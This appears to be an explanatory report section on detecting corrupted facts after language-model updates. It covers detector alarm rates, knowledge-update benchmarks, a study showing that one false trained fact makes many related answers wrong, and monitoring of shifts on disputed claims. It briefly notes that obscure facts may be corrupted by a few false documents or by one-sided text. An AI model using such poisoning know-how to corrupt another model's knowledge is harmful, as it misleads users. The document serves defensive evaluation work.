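In a hypothetical case, a developer monitors 100,000 facts, and an update corrupts 100 of them. A detector flags 95 per cent of the corrupted facts and 5 per cent of the other 99,900. It therefore raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.9 per cent of its alarms are true.

Now suppose that 500 of the other facts changed legitimately, and that every one of these changes triggers the detector.

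| | Facts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 100 | 95 |
| Legitimately updated | 500 | 500 |
| Unchanged | 99,400 | 4,970 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,565 |

The share of alarms that point to corruption falls to 1.7 per cent. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 464 hours to find 95 errors.

A detector that never flagged an unchanged fact would leave fewer alarms to check, but it still wouldn't distinguish wrong changes from right ones. Of its 595 alarms, 500 would be legitimate updates, correctly flagged because the answers had changed.

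A dated database removes many of these alarms. Suppose it holds the correct current answer for 80 per cent of the facts in each row, and a program clears every alarm where the updated model's answer matches the database. In 76 of the remaining alarms, the model's answer differs from the database, and all 76 are real corruption. The other 1,113 concern facts missing from the database, and only 19 of those are corruption.

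But the developer could have found the contradicted answers without a detector, by comparing all the model's answers with the database. The detector matters most for facts that the database doesn't cover, and the share of true alarms for those facts is still 1.7 per cent. It could also give an early warning when the model is starting to lose a covered fact but still answers correctly, and then the program shouldn't clear the alarm.

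Writing the old answer back after every alarm, without review, could do more damage than the update did. When Thede and colleagues applied real Wikidata changes to Llama 2 7B one after another, the editing methods ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. Here the developer would make 5,565 edits to correct 95 errors, and would undo 500 good updates.

### Tests with changed and unchanged facts

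Several recent benchmarks measure whether a model can learn changed facts without losing the rest. *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (Choi, 2026) used monthly Wikidata changes from January 2024 to December 2025 (4,739 in total). The control was a separate set of well-known, unchanged facts that never appeared in training. Choi scored each question by whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than wrong answers of the same kind.

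In the main method, which Choi calls replay, the model trained each month on all the facts that had changed so far. It protects earlier updates but not what the model learned in its original training. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over the 24 months for Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA adapters of different ranks.

| Adapter rank | Changed facts | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|
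| 8 | 84.6 | 73.9 |
| 16 | 91.1 | 74.0 |
| 32 | 95.3 | 72.3 |
| 64 | 97.6 | 70.2 |
| 72 | 97.9 | 68.2 |

Larger adapters learned more of the changes but, above rank 16, lost more of the control facts. The trade-off was much milder in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where increasing the rank from 8 to 72 raised the score on changed facts by 16.6 points and lowered it on unchanged facts by 1.2 points. Only the smallest and largest ranks had three runs each. The collection consists largely of changes of sports team, so the results may not apply to medicine or politics.

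The timing of the test also affected the result. Choi compared replay with a method that needs less compute, which retrained on the whole history only every six months and used a small adapter between retrainings. On changed facts, this method was 4.9 points behind rank-8 replay in month 23 and 13.1 points ahead in month 24, just after it had retrained. A developer who checks facts only after a major retraining could miss errors that users see in the months between.

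*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B with changes between four Wikipedia snapshots, from November 2025 to February 2026. It scored answers with F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. One method trained each new version partly to imitate the previous one, which was supposed to protect unchanged facts, but the score on those facts fell from about 0.30 after the first round of changes to 0.15 after the third. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, was the only weight-changing method whose scores on changed and unchanged facts did not move in opposite directions.

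The method that scored best on changed facts reached only 0.24, and it rewrote the model's instructions without changing the weights. The score on unchanged facts still fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A wrong answer after an update therefore doesn't prove that training damaged the weights, so a developer should test the new instructions with the old weights before attempting a repair.

Benchmarks built from real events stop being useful once newer models have trained on text about those events. Researchers can avoid this by changing established facts, for example by moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, but the new fact then conflicts with the other facts the model has learned about the country. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, measured how entrenched such facts are by counting the Wikipedia pages that mention both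 the subject and the original answer. In MQuAKE-CF, a benchmark of altered facts, 38 per cent of these subject-answer pairs appeared together on at least 1,000 pages. After training on altered facts of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 18 per cent of questions about related facts.

Their alternative is a set of 41 invented events from 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. They checked the events for consistency by hand and corrected about 35 per cent of the people, places and other items that a language model had generated. Because they invented the events, they know the right answers, and real news can't make those answers out of date before 2030. The invented events provide a standard for judging changes in a laboratory test, but not in a real update.

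*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) notes that few benchmarks update the same fact repeatedly. A model might handle the change from Scholz to Merz but still confuse the order of three chancellors learned in a row.

### Which facts to check first

Since nobody can review everything, it would help to know which facts an update is most likely to damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied this using a network of 432,562 facts they had verified against Wikidata. Two facts are one link apart if they share a person, place or thing. A fact counts as popular if many other facts in the network have the same answer, such as "United States".

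In each run, the researchers trained a model on a false answer to one question, such as Lyon for the capital of France. The training set contained 150 questions and answers that stated the falsehood and 500 on other topics. They then tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links, using only questions the model had answered correctly before the training. Their "flip rate" is the percentage of these answers that became wrong. It counts any wrong answer, so it covers forgetting as well as corruption.

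For the protected rows in the Qwen3.5-9B table, training included a penalty that kept the model's answers to 100 other questions close to its original answers.

| Protected questions | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 74.6 |
| Random facts | 82.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.9 |
| Rare facts | 92.5 | 72.1 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.2 |
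| Popular facts | 81.1 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 63.4 | 63.9 |

These losses are very large for a single false fact, and they hardly shrink after the second link. The error could have spread across many links between facts, or the training could have damaged the model's answers in general. The researchers included 50 unrelated questions as a control for general damage, but they report no score for them.

Another of their experiments suggests general damage. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 100 altered facts at once and tested it on questions that shared no person, place or thing with those facts. Without protection, about 90 per cent of the previously correct answers became wrong. The flip rate also depends heavily on the model and the set of tests. In a larger analysis, it was 52 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and 21 per cent for Gemma 4 31B.

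Comparing popular and rare facts is more useful, because both went through the same training. In all four models, popular facts near the changed one became wrong more often than rare ones. Similar names explained little of the damage. Pairs with nearly identical names had a flip rate of 64 per cent but made up less than 1 per cent of cases.

One possible reason is that a model can get a popular answer right by guessing. A model that answers "United States" whenever it is unsure will often be correct, but such answers may be easy to disturb. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that popular facts share more of the model's internal pathways with other facts. Asking the same questions in several wordings before the update would help separate the two explanations, because guesses should vary more with the wording.

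The paper's other main claim, that changing a popular fact does wider damage than changing a rare one, has weaker support. In the unprotected runs behind the table, the average flip rate was higher after changing a rare fact (85.1 per cent) than after changing a popular one (80.5 per cent). This runs against the claim, but the difference may be due to chance because each group had only ten changed facts.

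A developer with limited time could start with popular facts linked to the subjects of the new text. These are easy to check because databases usually cover them, and a sharp rise in errors would be a warning of wider damage. The developer should also check a random sample of obscure facts, which may take fewer false documents to corrupt. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate among obscure facts is probably below 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce a clean sample only about one time in 20.

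### What developers publish about changed facts

Developers' public documents give users little help in telling a wrong change from a right one. Neither OpenAI's release notes nor Cursor's account of its regression tests shows whether a particular answer changed from right to wrong. Anthropic's use of separate identifiers for model versions is more useful, because outsiders can ask the old and new versions the same questions while both remain available.

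These are product documents, so they don't show whether the companies compare individual facts internally, or whether any of them reports the results in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. A useful system card entry would give the number of facts tested, how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and the source and date of the answer key. It would also state how many changes the developer judged legitimate and who made that judgement.

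### Claims with no agreed answer

Some questions have no answer that everyone accepts, so a developer can't obtain an answer key for them, however many sources reviewers check. For example, Morocco claims Western Sahara as part of its territory, an independence movement claims it as a separate state, and governments disagree about which claim to recognise.

A monitor can still measure whether an update has shifted the model towards one side. If the model gave two positions equal probability before the update and gives them 0.9 and 0.1 afterwards, the difference between their log-likelihoods has moved from 0 to about 2.2. The calculation doesn't assume that either position is correct, but a shift of that size is a reason to check the update for one-sided text.

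The developer can also monitor narrower questions that do have answers, such as what Morocco claims and which governments support it. This would have worked for the Australian bushfires too, because the number of people police charged with deliberately lighting fires is on record, even if people disagree about how much arson contributed to the disaster.

Someone still has to decide which disputes are genuine. An update that led a model to present the safety of routine vaccines as an open question would be corruption, even though the model would only have become less certain. New evidence also sometimes settles a real dispute, and a developer who then restored the old model's even balance between the two sides would be undoing a legitimate update.
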